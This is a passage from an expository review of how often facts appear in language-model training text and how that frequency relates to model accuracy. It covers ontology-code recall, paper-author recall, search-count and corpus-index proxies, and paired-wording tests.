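*Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2024) used web-search counts to study language models. An ontology here is a catalogue that gives each concept a label and a code. In the Gene Ontology, which describes what genes do, "kidney development" has the code GO:0001822 and "kidney morphogenesis" has GO:0060993. The label doesn't indicate the code, so a model can give the right code only if it has learned the pair.

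They gave four models the label and asked for the code. Besides the Gene Ontology, they used ICD-10 (the World Health Organization's classification of diseases), Uberon (a catalogue of animal anatomy) and a sample from Wikidata.

| Catalogue | Concepts tested | Pythia-12B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | 11,494 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 24.9% | 37.5% |
| Gene Ontology | 42,854 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 12.7% |
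| Uberon | 15,543 | 0% | <0.1% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Wikidata | 30,000 | 0% | <0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The ICD-10 scores may include some informed guesses, because related diseases share the first characters of their codes.

Bombieri and colleagues estimated how often each pair appears online by searching Google for the label and the code together, each in quotation marks, and recording the number of results. The typical number was highest for ICD-10, followed by the Gene Ontology, Wikidata and Uberon, which is nearly the same order as the models' accuracies. Wikidata covers many familiar things, but few web pages print its codes next to their names, and the models almost never knew the codes. As in Kandpal and colleagues' study of quiz questions, how often the pair appears seems to matter more than how well known the subject is.

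Within ICD-10 and the Gene Ontology, they sorted the concepts by search count into 50 groups and calculated each model's accuracy in each group. They then measured how well the two rankings agreed with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a group's rank by popularity and its rank by accuracy, and n is the number of groups.

| Rank correlation over 50 groups | Pythia-12B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
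|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | 0.850 | 0.924 | 0.993 | 0.982 |
| ICD-10 | 0.692 | 0.901 | 0.933 | 0.919 |

With 50 groups, a group's two ranks typically differ by two or three places at a correlation of 0.98 and by about eleven at 0.69. GPT-4 gave the right code for every concept in some of the most popular Gene Ontology groups.

Some models also favoured popular codes when they were wrong. The models often gave the same code for different labels. Across the 42,854 Gene Ontology labels, Pythia-12B produced only 1,353 different codes and GPT-4 produced 12,308. Bombieri and colleagues took each model's 500 most repeated codes and compared the number from each popularity group with the number expected from the group's size. On the Gene Ontology, popular codes were over-represented in the answers of Pythia-12B, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.95, but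 not in those of GPT-4. On ICD-10, only Pythia-12B and Gemini showed this pattern. It resembles silent substitution, but a wrong code does not show whether the model confused two concepts or guessed.

Popular concepts also got steadier answers. To measure this, Bombieri and colleagues put each question M times, counted the number of different answers U, and calculated

steadiness = 1 − (U − 1)/(M − 1).

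The consistency score falls as a model gives more distinct codes for the same concept, so eleven attempts that produce three different codes score 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The researchers tested 20 concepts from each group on all the models except GPT-4, varying the prompt in three ways. Repeating an identical question with the randomness setting at zero didn't help, because the models repeated wrong answers as consistently as right ones. When the randomness was raised in steps, GPT-3.5's consistency across the 50 groups had a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.95 on the Gene Ontology and 0.87 on ICD-10. Asking in five languages gave 0.85 and 0.77. The correlations for the other two models were lower, between 0.54 and 0.81. A code that changes between attempts is therefore a sign that the answer may be wrong, and this check doesn't require a search engine.

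### Weak points in the evidence

Averaging over groups makes the link look stronger than it is for single concepts, as in Kandpal and colleagues' plots. Each group also counts equally in the correlation, although the least popular groups contain far more concepts than the most popular ones. Rank correlation can also be high when accuracy is low. GPT-4 has a rank correlation of 0.98 on the Gene Ontology but gets 87% of the codes wrong.

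Bombieri and colleagues also report a test of Granger causality, which economists use on time series. It asks whether past values of one series help predict another, beyond what that other series' own past already predicts. With three earlier values, the equation is

yᵢ = a + b₁yᵢ₋₁ + b₂yᵢ₋₂ + b₃yᵢ₋₃ + c₁xᵢ₋₁ + c₂xᵢ₋₂ + c₃xᵢ₋₃,

and the test asks whether the c terms improve the prediction. Here y is accuracy, x is the search count, and i is the position of a group in the popularity ranking rather than a date.

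Bombieri and colleagues argue that the test also suits data with a clear order but no dates. But the popularity groups are not points in time, and search counts in groups 14 to 16 cannot affect accuracy in group 17, so a positive result shows only that two rising curves have related shapes. All four models pass on the Gene Ontology, but oddly, only Pythia-12B passes on ICD-10, where it got just 0.6% of the codes right. If the test were detecting an effect of training text, GPT-4 should show it at least as clearly. The test therefore adds little to the correlations.

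Bombieri and colleagues' third check compares their web counts with counts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Two collections of PubMed text make up about 13% of the Pile, the dataset on which Pythia-12B trained. The Pile was no longer available to them, so they repeated their Google searches, restricted to PubMed's website. The PubMed counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the whole-web counts and 0.87 with Pythia-12B's accuracy on the Gene Ontology.

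That gives the proxy some support, but both sets of counts came from Google, so any error in Google's estimates could affect both in the same way. The PubMed pages in Google's index also differ from the copy in the Pile. These problems are less likely to explain the zero counts. Of Uberon's 15,543 codes, 15,494 did not appear in PubMed at all, and Pythia-12B got none of them right. Researchers can avoid using Google by counting directly in the training text of open models.

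### Authors of scientific papers

In November 2026, Zhong and colleagues used citation counts as a proxy instead. They asked models who wrote a scientific paper and used the number of times other papers had cited it to estimate how often that fact appears in training text. The two should be linked because each citing paper normally prints the title and at least some of the authors in its reference list.

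The researchers started with 10 million randomly chosen records and kept 1.92 million English-language papers published up to 2019. From these they drew 9,108 papers across eight scientific fields and 13 citation bands. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each paper's title and year and asked for a list of its authors. The instructions allowed no other kind of answer, so a model that could not identify the authors had to invent names or disobey them.

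If M is the number of correct names, H the number of false ones and U the number of real authors missing from the answer, then

error rate = (H + U) / (M + H + U).

Suppose a paper has four authors and the model gives three names, two of them correct. Then M = 2, H = 1 and U = 2, and the error rate is 3/5, or 60%.

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all had error rates above 98% on papers with at most two citations. On papers with more than 4,096 citations, their error rates were 36.4%, 36.2% and 16.9%, respectively. The models were at least a year old when the study appeared, so newer ones may do better.

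Most of the improvement came among the most-cited papers. GPT-4o's error rate was still about 94% for papers with 65 to 128 citations, and nearly 96% of the full collection has 128 citations or fewer. The sample contains far more highly cited papers than a random draw would, so the models' average error rates of 85 to 91% understate how often they would fail on an ordinary paper.

Zhong and colleagues, unlike Bombieri and colleagues, report correlations across single papers. The rank correlation between citations and error rate was −0.385 for GPT-4o, −0.462 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and −0.472 for DeepSeek-R1. These are much weaker than the correlations over 50 groups, although the tasks and proxies differ too. Citation counts are useful for estimating the error rate over many papers, but they poorly predict which papers a model will get right.

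The link remained after controlling for field, publication year, title length and number of authors. With these controls, each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by 34 to 36%. One doubling would lower an error rate of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) to about 85% (odds of about 5.8 to 1).

The models also did better on first authors than on later ones. Among answers with at least one correct name, GPT-4o missed the first author 41.7% of the time and the tenth author 70.5%. Frequency may be part of the reason, since many citations include only the first author's name and "et al."

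### Search counts, corpus counts and citations

To check that citations reflect how often a paper appears in text, Zhong and colleagues compared them with two other counts for a sample of 6,048 papers. The first was Google's search-result count for the title and all the authors, each in quotation marks. A commercial data-collection service ran the searches, and technical problems reduced the usable results to 5,179. The second was the number of times the title and first author occur together in the training text of OLMo 2, which they looked up with infini-gram, a search tool for open training collections.

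Some of the Google counts were absurd. Google reported 49.3 million results for "Is this tragic or comic", a paper by H. White that has never been cited. The title is short and consists of ordinary words, so the search probably matched many unrelated pages. To reduce such errors, Zhong and colleagues removed the highest fifth of the counts in each citation band. The table shows five of the 13 bands.

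| Citations | Google count, mean | Google count, median | Google mean after removing top fifth | OLMo 2 text, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 197,239 | 2 | 3.2 | 0.02 |
| 33–64 | 476 | 3 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 129–256 | 214 | 4 | 4.3 | 11 |
| 513–1,024 | 152 | 6.5 | 22.6 | 34 |
| 4,097 or more | 1,415 | 182 | 282 | 661 |

Before the removal, the least cited papers had the highest average of any band, and that one title accounted for about 60% of that average. Zhong and colleagues chose the cut-off after several trials, which would normally be suspicious, but the medians rise even when nothing is removed.

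The more serious problem is that the Google count hardly changes between 0 and 128 citations, whether one uses the median or the trimmed mean. It can separate famous papers from the rest, but not a paper with 100 citations from one with none. In several bands, the highest count left after the removal is exactly 10, the number of results on one Google page. The collection service may sometimes have counted the results on the page instead of reading Google's estimate.

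The corpus counts start rising earlier, but they are sensitive to small changes in wording. When Zhong and colleagues capitalised every word of the title, the average count for the most cited papers fell from 661 to 18.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that citation counts are the best of the three measures because they are stable and easy to obtain. That is probably right for papers, but the evidence is partly circular, since they validate citations against two measures they consider unreliable. The citation counts date from September 2025, so they include some citations made after the models were trained. The same number of citations may also mean different amounts of training text in different fields. GPT-4o's rank correlation was −0.476 in computer science, where most papers are free online, but only −0.228 in materials science. They suspect that more materials science papers are behind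 paywalls or in files that are hard to convert to text.

Citation counts are also of limited use outside academic work, because nobody keeps them for a drug's side effect, a machine part or a legal term. For these, researchers have to use search counts, page views or counts in an open collection instead.

### Recognising the right authors

A model that cannot name a paper's authors may still recognise them. Zhong and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o four lists of names for each of the 9,108 papers, one of them correct. Guessing would succeed a quarter of the time, so they corrected the scores for chance:

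corrected score = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75.

In the first version, the three wrong lists contained random researchers from the same field. In a harder version, each wrong list kept the first author and replaced one of the others with someone who had worked with the first author. The table compares these scores with GPT-4o's recall, which is 1 minus the error rate. The recall scores come from a second way of marking the answers, so they don't quite match the error rates given earlier.

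| Citations | Recall | Recognition, random names | Recognition, one collaborator swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.9% | 78.9% | 52.8% |
| 17–32 | 3.3% | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| 129–256 | 7.5% | 98.3% | 78.7% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 27.1% | 98.2% | 86.8% |
| 4,097 or more | 64.5% | 100% | 94.5% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models' errors on rarely cited papers come mostly from failing to retrieve stored information, not from lacking it. This agrees with what Calderon and colleagues found for facts from Wikipedia, but there are reasons to think the recognition scores are too high.

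Random researchers make an implausible team because real coauthors often share a country, a laboratory or a narrow speciality, and the title may hint at which. The version with collaborators removes many of these clues but introduces another. Suppose the real authors are A, B, C and D, and the wrong lists are A, X, C, D; A, B, Y, D; and A, B, C, Z. Someone who had never heard of the paper could find the right list by choosing the most common name in each position. This method fails for papers with one or two authors, and GPT-4o may not have used it, but the design doesn't rule it out.

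The corpus counts are also evidence against the idea that GPT-4o has stored most of these facts. The titles and first authors of the least cited papers hardly ever occur together in OLMo 2's training text. GPT-4o may have trained on many more bibliographic records, and the exact search misses some variants, but a corrected score of 79% for such papers is surprisingly high. GPT-4o has probably stored something about many papers whose authors it cannot name. It is still uncertain how much of the gap comes from failed retrieval.

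### Signs of rarity inside the model

A model's internal state also contains information about how well known a paper is. Zhong and colleagues examined two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, because the internal workings of GPT-4o and Claude are not accessible. They recorded the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text, at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the logarithm of the paper's citation count from those numbers.

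On papers left out of the fitting, the formula explained 61.5% of the variation in log citations for Qwen and 58.5% for Mistral. A formula based only on the wording of the title explained 13%, and one based on the field, year, title length and number of authors explained 4%. After Zhong and colleagues removed everything the title could predict, the hidden states still explained about half of the variation. When they shuffled the citation counts, the prediction failed completely, as expected.

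Qwen also made fewer errors on papers with higher predicted citation counts. Its error rate was 99.4% on the tenth of papers with the lowest predictions and 84.3% on the tenth with the highest. Developers might use such a signal to warn a user before the model answers, although Qwen was usually wrong even on the papers with the highest predictions.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether the hidden states affect the answers by altering those states. They calculated the average difference between the hidden states for papers the model answered correctly and those for papers it answered wrongly, then shifted the states in the direction of wrong answers. On 50 papers that Qwen normally handled well, this raised the error rate from 10% to 70%. Shifts of the same size in random directions also raised it, to between 30% and 48%. A shift in the opposite direction did not help the model answer papers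 it had got wrong. The experiment is small, but it suggests that this part of the hidden state influences the answer.

### Google's counts in 2026

Google's search counts have become harder to obtain and less trustworthy since Bombieri and colleagues collected theirs. In May 2024, Google moved the count from the main results page to a "Tools" menu (Search Engine Roundtable, *Number Of Search Results Dropped Google Search Results Page (Hidden Under Tools)*, 2024). It has since tested removing the count altogether (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Explains Why Its Hiding Results Count In Search*).

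A study of thousands of terms needs to collect counts automatically, which has become especially difficult. Google has no public version of its Web Search Service, which lets programs run searches (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Web Search Service API Documentation Removed*). In September 2025, Google also stopped letting users see 100 results on one page, partly to deter automated collection. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Bringing Back 100 Search Results Parameter?*, reports signs in late October 2026 that the option may return.

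In 2026, Google also began giving some automated collectors false results. Beus, the founder of SISTRIX, a company that sells search data, writes in *Why Google ranking data collection is changing* that since September some automated searches have returned pages that look genuine but differ greatly from what an ordinary user would get. Ahrefs' *An update on Google's poisoning of search results* (2026) puts the share of affected results at 5% to 20%, depending on the company that collects them.

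Nozzle's *Google Plays Dumb*, based on 248 million results pages, reports that Google sometimes returned results for only one word of a query. A search for "easy strawberry jam" produced pages about the television series *Easy*. This happened on and off from March 2026, and from 16 September it affected up to two fifths of results pages a day. These companies describe false results, not false counts, but a count shown on such a page could easily belong to the wrong query. The error could be very large for a rare technical phrase that contains one common word.

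New large-scale studies should therefore not rely on automatically collected Google counts unless they can check them against another source. Older counts do not have this fault, but nobody can now repeat the searches under the same conditions.

Checking a few terms by hand is still reasonable. For a very rare term, paging through to the last result is better than trusting the estimate. In Nakov's example, the estimate was 10,200 pages, but only 340 were listed. The listed number may be somewhat low because Google leaves out very similar pages. Reading the results also shows whether they use the term in the intended sense and whether they explain it or only mention it.

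## Counting in open training corpora

Some developers publish their training text, so anyone can count a term directly instead of estimating its frequency from a search engine. Researchers often use the Pile, Dolma (about 3 trillion tokens, the training text of the first OLMo models) and RedPajama, an open attempt to reproduce the training text of Meta's LLaMA. Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so researchers index the text first.

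### How a suffix array finds a phrase

A suffix here is everything from some point in a text to its end. A suffix array lists the starting points of all the suffixes in alphabetical order. The sentence "the nurse saw the doctor and the nurse left" has nine words and therefore nine suffixes:

| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the nurse left |
| 2 | 5 | doctor and the nurse left |
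| 3 | 9 | left |
| 4 | 8 | nurse left |
| 5 | 2 | nurse saw the doctor and the nurse left |
| 6 | 3 | saw the doctor and the nurse left |
| 7 | 4 | the doctor and the nurse left |
| 8 | 7 | the nurse left |
| 9 | 1 | the nurse saw the doctor and the nurse left |

The array is only the middle column. Suffixes that begin with the same phrase are always next to each other. To count "the nurse", a program checks the middle row, finds that "the nurse" comes later in the alphabet than "nurse saw", and discards the first five rows. It keeps halving what remains until it has the first and last rows that begin with the phrase, here 8 and 9. The count is 9 − 8 + 1 = 2, and the array also gives the positions, words 7 and 1. With a trillion positions, finding each of those two rows takes about 40 steps, and doubling the collection adds one more.

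In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) applied this to whole training collections, using tokens instead of words. Their index takes seven bytes per token (two for the token, five for its entry in the array), so RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens need about 10 terabytes of disk. One machine with 128 processors built the array in about two days. Counting a phrase of any length takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. They also indexed Dolma, the Pile and a web collection called C4, and gave the public access to the indexes through a web page.

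*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a compressed successor that needs much less space. Its index of 46 terabytes of text is 44% of the size of the text and took 50 days to build on one machine. It answers short queries within 0.4 seconds. It searches raw characters instead of tokens, so it doesn't depend on any model's tokeniser, but a search for "statin" also matches the end of "nystatin", an unrelated antifungal drug.

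Measuring how often a fact appears in a corpus usually requires counting how often pairs of names occur together. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched about 2 trillion tokens of Dolma for some 10,000 names and recorded which ones occurred together. They searched the fixed-length sequences OLMo was trained on, because training often splits a long document and separates two names that appear in it. The search took about a day on 900 processors. Counts from whole documents were only slightly higher (the fitted slope was 0.94), so counting by document, which takes less computation, is usually good enough.

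### What an exact count misses

A search counts only the exact string typed. Capitalization alone can change the count greatly, as Zhong and colleagues found with the titles of scientific papers, and differences in wording matter even more. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to pick out key phrases from the questions in NQ-Open, a quiz collection, then searched RedPajama for them, varying the capitalization and spacing. About 55% of the phrases had no matches, including "completion of tower of london", although RedPajama surely contains text that describes the building of the Tower in different words.

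Long strings are nearly always rare. In CoQA, a collection of questions about short passages, 25% of the five-token sequences in the questions never occur in RedPajama, including ordinary ones such as "asked king to send him". A count of zero is therefore strong evidence of rarity for a single technical word but weak evidence for a phrase.

A count can also be too high. A string search for "Java" counts the island, the coffee and the programming language together. Copies of the same document inflate counts too. The Pile repeats English Wikipedia by design, so it holds 16.9 million Wikipedia documents, although Wikipedia had only about 6 million English articles at the time. Because the model trains on every copy, the count is correct as a number of exposures, but it overstates the variety of the text.

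These indexes also leave out data from later training. After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example conversations and with reinforcement learning, and a term may occur there as well. Counts in the pretraining data therefore reflect a base model's exposure to a term better than the finished assistant's.

### Do counts help to detect wrong answers?

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues tested whether counts can be used to detect wrong answers. They gave two models trained on RedPajama, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and CoQA. They treated any wrong answer as a hallucination, a term that usually means a false or unsupported statement from a model. For each question and answer, they averaged the RedPajama counts of the n-grams (sequences of n consecutive tokens).

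The counts alone were weak predictors of whether an answer was correct. The best measures based on the question reached an AUROC of about 0.6 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher count than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For CoQA, where the passage supplies the answer, counts for the question had no measurable relation to accuracy. The model's own confidence, measured by the average log probability of its answer, was consistently a better predictor than the counts.

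The frequency of the answer itself had a less simple relationship with accuracy. In the two quiz collections, more frequent answers were more likely to be right up to some threshold, but very frequent answers were often wrong because many were stock phrases. In CoQA, the answer's frequency strongly predicted correctness when only exact matches with the reference counted, and noticeably less strongly under looser marking. This difference may be partly because short answers are both more frequent and more likely to match exactly.

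The researchers then trained classifiers to separate right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each. The table gives results for small decision trees using confidence alone, then confidence and counts together.

| Questions | Model size | Marking | Confidence only | With counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7 billion | exact | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| CoQA | 7 billion | exact | 71.2% | 72.8% |
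| NQ-Open | 7 billion | exact | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| NQ-Open | 7 billion | looser | 50.1% | 61.0% |
| NQ-Open | 3 billion | looser | 60.2% | 55.1% |

The 14-point gain on NQ-Open is less impressive than it looks. A single confidence cut-off already scored 64.2% there, and results varied by several points between repetitions. The larger set of inputs also included the probability the model assigned to the question, so the counts may not explain the whole gain. In one tree, a count-based measure isolated 57 wrong answers, but in the examples from that group the model had only repeated the marker that opens a question in the prompt, a formatting failure that has little to do with rare knowledge. With the smaller model, adding counts made the result worse. Counts might add a little to a confidence score, but this study gives no good reason to rely on them for single answers.

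### Popular wording and test scores

*Lexical Popularity* (Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli, 2026) examined whether models do better on test items whose wording is common in their training text. The study used two OLMo and two Pythia models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and took counts from Dolma and the Pile with infini-gram. Four of the eight tests covered grammar, and the other four required common sense or an understanding of context.

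The popularity score works on sequences of seven tokens. Each sequence gets a score from 1 to 10 according to the tenth of the test's counts into which its own count falls, and an item's popularity is the average over its sequences. Where a model chooses between two options, the study compares them:

relative popularity = (popularity of correct option − popularity of wrong option) / popularity of correct option.

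The researchers split each test at the median popularity. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, accuracy was up to 20% higher in the more popular half. The difference was small on the grammar tests and absent on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. The popularity measure compares the right option with the wrong one, so these results mainly show that models favour familiar wording, and they do not show that items about rare things are harder.

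A second experiment replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning. The synonyms were rarer overall. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. Guessing would score 50% on all these tests, so the last column shows what share of its margin above 50% the model lost.

| Test | Original | With synonyms | Margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|
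| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 79.2% | 64.6% | 50% |
| Cause and effect (COPA) | 85.0% | 65.0% | 57% |
| Pronoun reference (WinoGrande) | 69.1% | 62.3% | 36% |
| Determiner and noun agreement | 94.7% | 83.1% | 26% |
| Subject and verb agreement | 89.7% | 76.0% | 34% |
| Verbs and their arguments | 82.1% | 70.1% | 37% |

The table omits the fourth grammar test because the paper gives two incompatible original scores for it, about 76% and 99%. It also omits LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage. Accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 70.8% to 54.0%, but in the paper's example the required word changed from "registration" to "enrollment", so the replacement words may be less natural as well as rarer.

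Rarity probably explains only part of these losses. The program picked a synonym at random from the right group, and some of the results are odd. A woman who "was arrested" became one who "was collared", and exploring a museum became searching it. Llama 3.1 8B judged that about 95% of a sample kept their meaning, but it had been instructed not to count unusual words against a sentence. Ruzzetti and colleagues also show that popularity fell for items where the model's answer changed from right to wrong, but they don't compare this with the items it still got right, whose wording had presumably become less popular too.

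Memorising the test items does not seem to be the explanation. Ruzzetti and colleagues gave each model the first half of an item and checked whether it could reproduce the rest, and also tried three related measures. A classifier using these scores predicted the model's accuracy about as well as one that always guessed "correct".

### General word-frequency lists

A word-frequency list is the easiest proxy to use. One widely used source is wordfreq, a free software library by Robyn Speer. It combines counts from Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books and social media for about 40 languages and can report Zipf values. Its larger lists stop at about one occurrence per 100 million words, a Zipf value of 1, so the library returns zero for a technical term that occurs twice per billion words.

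wordfreq estimates a phrase's frequency from the frequencies of its separate words, using the formula 1/f = 1/f₁ + 1/f₂ + …. Two words with Zipf values of 4 give a phrase value of 3.7, even if the words have never appeared side by side. Its data also reflect the web before chatbots, since Speer stopped updating the library in 2024, partly because machine-generated text had spread widely. It is suitable for ranking everyday words by familiarity but almost useless for determining which of two specialist terms is rarer.

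Single-word frequencies can still predict a good deal about whole tests. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models from scratch on four web collections and measured how well each collection's word frequencies matched those of ten tests. Their measure is

−Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w),

where Q(w) is a word's share of the test and P(w) its share of the training text. A lower value means a closer match. In their main comparison, the collection with the closer match always gave the higher accuracy. All four collections contained nearly all of the tests' vocabulary, so the difference lay in how often the words occurred.

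The researchers then filtered two of the collections to match seven of the tests more closely and trained new models on the same number of tokens. For one collection, average accuracy on those tests rose by about 14 points for each one-bit improvement in the match, while accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the training text. But choosing documents by their words also affects which subjects they cover, so the gain may come from relevant content rather than the words themselves.

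### Estimating frequency from the model

If a developer releases a model but not its training text, the tokeniser is the simplest place to look for evidence of token frequency. Byte-pair encoding merges the most common pairs first and numbers the new tokens in order, so a low number usually means a common token. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured the relation between number and frequency in known corpora and applied it to other tokenisers. The estimates had an average error of about 3% in the best controlled test and 5.7% for SmolLM, whose public data allowed a check. The method covers only strings that have their own token, and tokenisers usually split rare terms. Developers may also train a tokeniser on different text from the model.

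The model's weights contain frequency information as well. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that a single direction in the output weights of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models approximately encodes how common each token is. They write the model's probability for a token w as

p(w | context) ∝ (frequency of w)^λ × (support from the context for w),

where λ measures how far the model falls back on plain frequency. At λ = 1, a token that is 1,000 times as common starts with a 1,000-fold advantage; at λ = 0.5 the advantage is about 32-fold, and at 0 there is none. λ was high at the start of a passage and fell as the text supplied more information, but it stayed high when the researchers shuffled the words. This is direct evidence of a pull towards common tokens when a model has few clues. It is not yet a way to estimate unknown counts, because finding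 the direction requires known ones, and the fit leaves out the rarest 30% of tokens.

Merullo and colleagues came closer to estimating the frequency of a name. They studied relations such as "lead singer of", which connects John Lennon to the Beatles. A model gets from one to the other through many layers of calculation, but for some relations a simple linear formula gives nearly the same result:

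o ≈ Ws + b,

where s is the model's hidden state for the subject, o is its hidden state just before it gives the answer, and W and b are fixed for the relation. To test a formula, the researchers used it to edit the subject's hidden state and checked whether the answer changed as intended, for example from trumpet to guitar as the instrument Miles Davis plays.

The formulas worked better for relations whose subjects and answers occurred together more often (correlation 0.82). The correlation was weaker with the count of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time on average once the pairs in a relation occurred together about 1,000 times in the training text for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Models can recall answers at much lower counts. With solved examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation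 correctly 84% of the time, although stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average.

Merullo and colleagues then used how well the formulas worked to predict counts. Within one model, the predicted count for an answer such as "The Beatles" was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. When they fitted the method on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, the figure was 65%, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. When they fitted it on GPT-J and applied it to OLMo, the figure was 49%, compared with 41%. In most tests, predictions of how often two names occur together were little better than guessing the average.

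Single estimates can be very inaccurate. For "Princess Diana", which occurs 27,094 times in the Pile, the method predicted 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. For the constellation Boötes, which occurs 2,817 times, it predicted nearly a million. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so it can't be used on GPT or Claude.

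### Choosing a proxy

The errors in the table are not on a common scale, because each study checked its measure differently.

| Measure | What it counts | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search of an open collection | Occurrences of one string | Milliseconds with a public index; about two days and 10 terabytes to index 1.4 trillion tokens | None for the string itself; can be large for the concept |
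| Relevant document count | Documents that mention both subject and answer | About three weeks on 128 processor cores for 2.1 terabytes | 40% of sampled documents had no useful information |
| Search-result count | Pages that a search engine reports | Low for a few terms, high for thousands | 30-fold in one checked case |
| Citation count | Papers that cite a given paper | Low | No direct measure; papers only |
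| Word-frequency list | A word's rate in general text | Almost none | No value for very rare words; phrases only estimated |
| Tokeniser numbers | A token's share of the tokeniser's training text | Low, given comparable public text | 3% to 6%, for strings with their own token |
| Linear formulas in the model | Occurrences of a name | High; needs the model's weights | Off by more than a factor of ten in 30% to 51% of cases |

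If a model's training text is public, the best way to start is to search it for exact matches of the term and its main spelling variants, then read some of the matches. If the training text is secret, searching an open collection is probably still the best choice. Kandpal and colleagues found that facts rank in nearly the same order of frequency across large collections, so a term that is rare in both Dolma and RedPajama is likely to be rare in the secret text too. The main exceptions would be subjects on which the developer has bought or written its own material.

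## What changes when the meaning stays fixed and the words become rarer

In a paired test, researchers ask a model the same question twice, once in common words and once in rarer ones, to separate the effect of wording from the effect of missing knowledge. If the model fails only one version, the wording is the likely reason.

### How paired tests work

Let n be the number of pairs, b the number that a model gets right only in the commoner wording, and c the number it gets right only in the rarer wording. The effect of the wording on accuracy is

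(b − c) / n.

Pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. In Nishida and colleagues' pilot with alternative names, the model was right only with the article title in 2,821 pairs (b) and only with the alternative name in 608 (c), out of 14,489 pairs (n). Using the article title therefore raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points. The size of c also gives some idea of the noise, since almost any change of wording alters a few answers. If b and c were both large and about equal, the model would be sensitive to wording but not to rarity.

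The main danger is that the new wording changes the meaning. Exact synonyms are scarce, and rare ones often have a narrower sense or suit only some settings. For example, Ruzzetti and colleagues' program replaced "arrested" with "collared" in describing a woman. The rarer paraphrase tends to stray further from the original, so the harm done by a bad paraphrase can look like an effect of rarity. Having people check the pairs helps. So does testing the original wording alongside both the common and the rare paraphrase, which shows how much harm rewriting does by itself.

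### Grade-school mathematics in commoner words

Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, propose that when two sentences mean the same, a model will do better with the one made of commoner words. They measure the frequency of a sentence x with K words as the geometric mean of the frequencies of its words:

sfreq(x) = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K)^(1/K).

The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so on the Zipf scale a sentence's value is the average of its words' Zipf values. Four words with values of 7, 6, 5 and 4 average 5.5. If a word with a value of 2 replaces the last one, the average falls to 5.0. In a sentence of twenty words, the same replacement lowers the average by only 0.1. The formula therefore suits sentences whose words are consistently rare or consistently common, but a single technical term in a long question barely changes the result. The formula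 also doesn't account for which words go together, so "powerful tea" gets a high value although English speakers say "strong tea".

To make the pairs, Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for twenty paraphrases of each sentence, ten in simpler, more common words and ten in more complex, rarer ones. They chose the paraphrases with the highest and lowest frequency, based on word frequencies from the wordfreq library. Three annotators with degrees related to English linguistics then compared both with the original, and the researchers kept a pair only if all three were sure that the meaning was the same. They kept 738 of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

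| Model | Rarer wording | Commoner wording | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 27.3% | 32.5% | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 59.5% | 67.1% | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 60.0% | 69.0% | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 61.0% | 68.6% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7% | 68.7% | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6% | 71.5% | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 80.5% | 88.8% | 8.3 |

The gains were smaller on common-sense questions, at about 2 points. On 114 tasks in which the model had to choose a software tool, they ranged from about 3 to 6 points.

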